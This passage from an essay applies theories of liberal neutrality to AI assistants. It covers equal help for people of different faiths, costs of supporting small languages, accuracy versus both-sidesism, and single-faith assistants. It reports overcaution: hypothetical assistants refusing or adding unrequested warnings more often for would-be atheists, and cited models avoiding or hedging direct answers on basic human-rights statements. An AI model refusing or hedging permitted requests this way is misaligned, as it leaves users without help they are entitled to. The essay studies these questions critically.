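| Answers with an unrequested warning | 10% | 45% |

The would-be atheists get worse help on every measure. The gap in quality looks like one point if the developer examines only the answers, but it is about 1.7 points if refusals are counted. The two groups should not always get the same number of warnings, since an assistant has good reason to warn someone who is leaving a group that shuns former members. But it should give the same warning when the same fact applies. If an atheist's family would be as upset by her conversion as a Catholic's family would be by his loss of faith, the assistant should mention this to both or to neither.

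Suppose the developer retrains the model, and both groups now get the results in the first column. Six months later, 60 percent of the would-be Catholics have found a community they like, but only 35 percent of the would-be atheists have, because most towns have a parish and few have a humanist group. The assistant has given both groups equal help with unequal outcomes, so it satisfies neutrality of treatment but not neutrality of effects. To equalise the outcomes, the developer would have to give the atheists much more help or make its advice to the Catholics worse.

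Patten's principle does not require that. It may still require some adjustment, because telling both groups to look for a local meeting would be identical advice but hardly comparable help. Suggesting an online group to the atheist would be an evenhanded substitute. The developer should also check the overall rates of refusals and warnings, not just the gap between the groups, because the assistant would also have passed the test by refusing 12 percent of each group's requests and adding warnings to 45 percent of its answers to each.

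### Equal shares for a small language

A reply to a Bahá'í costs about as much to generate as a reply to a Catholic, so a developer can rarely use cost to excuse worse religious advice. The system card for Fable 5.1 says that "output quality varies by language", and cost is a more plausible excuse there, because improving output in a language can require new text and expert reviewers even if few people speak it.

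Suppose a developer has 100 million users and spends $100 million a year on improving languages, or $1 per user. Making the assistant fluent in one more language costs $2 million. A language with 40 million users has a share of $40 million, which is more than enough. A language with 50,000 users has a share of only $50,000, and making the assistant fluent in it would cost $40 per user. Under Patten's per-person rule, the developer owes a language full fluency only if it has at least 2 million users.

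That is a harsh result, though the developer should count everyone who speaks the language. If 500,000 people speak it and most of them avoid using it with the assistant because the replies are poor, counting only current users would punish them for the earlier neglect. Counting all the speakers raises the share to $500,000, which is still only a quarter of the cost. Several companies could also split the cost of the text.

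Réaume's position again seems better than a strict per-person rule. A developer need not offer every language, but once it advertises one, speakers can reasonably expect help similar in quality to what it offers in other languages. This matters most for medical or legal questions, where a fluent but unreliable answer may be worse than none. If the developer cannot afford that quality, it should at least tell users which languages the assistant handles poorly.

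### Where equal help stops

An assistant can help people equally without agreeing with them equally. If a creationist asks how old the Earth is, the assistant should say about 4.5 billion years. If she asks for help with a Sunday-school lesson on Genesis, it should help her as well as it would help a geology teacher. Accurate information is useful under almost every conception of the good, and Anthropic lists factual accuracy beside even-handedness among the behaviours it wants from Claude. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly says that ChatGPT's personal settings change how it communicates facts but not the facts themselves.

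A developer would be unfair, however, if it held some outlooks to a stricter standard than others. An assistant that questions the evidence for the resurrection whenever somebody mentions Easter should not describe reincarnation without comment. Accuracy alone cannot prevent this unfairness. As Stray points out, people can mislead others with true statements by leaving out important facts or choosing convenient examples.

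Presenting every view as equally credible would also be a mistake, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". Stray and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by choosing disputes about policy, such as whether to tax carbon, over disputes about fact, such as whether the climate is changing. For other questions, Stray suggests leaving out views that few people hold, unless those views are consequential for many. In *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, Lena Slachmuijlder, who works on digital peacebuilding, writes that somebody then has to decide which views are fringe, and that people with better access to developers may have more influence over the decision. The number of people who hold a faith is also a poor guide to how well an assistant should help them with it. A faith with 5,000 members may be too small to include in every answer about God, but each member has as strong a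 claim as a Catholic to a good answer about her own life.

Patten draws a different line, at conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. It makes sense for an assistant to apply this line to requests. Suppose a father asks how to read his adult daughter's messages and cut off her money so that she cannot leave his church. He has no claim to help with that, however much help the assistant gives other parents. But if he asks how to tell her that he is worried, he should get the same help as a secular father whose daughter has joined a church.

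An assistant can also be too neutral about people's equal standing. Fisher and colleagues asked models about statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought these statements deserved direct answers. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent. Patten's principle does not support that caution, because he includes basic rights in the baseline against which he measures neutrality.

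Some companies openly build assistants for a single faith. Magisterium AI, for example, answers from Catholic teaching. Its users know this when they choose it, so it doesn't owe atheists equal treatment, just as a Christian bookshop doesn't have to stock their books. Stray and colleagues also say that society needs some AIs that people on all sides trust, but that not every AI needs to be neutral. Companies must still be honest about an assistant's outlook. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI lets outside developers customise its models but forbids them to present an assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

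Assistants of this kind often run on a large company's model, and Anthropic says that outside developers can configure Claude to reflect their own values within its usage policy. The company therefore provides a shared resource to these developers as well as to ordinary users. Neutral treatment would require it to offer a diocese, a mosque and a humanist association the same access at the same price. If it let the diocese build a Catholic assistant but refused to let the humanists build an atheist one, the humanists would have the same complaint as the hockey fan whose state taxed hockey tickets but exempted baseball tickets.
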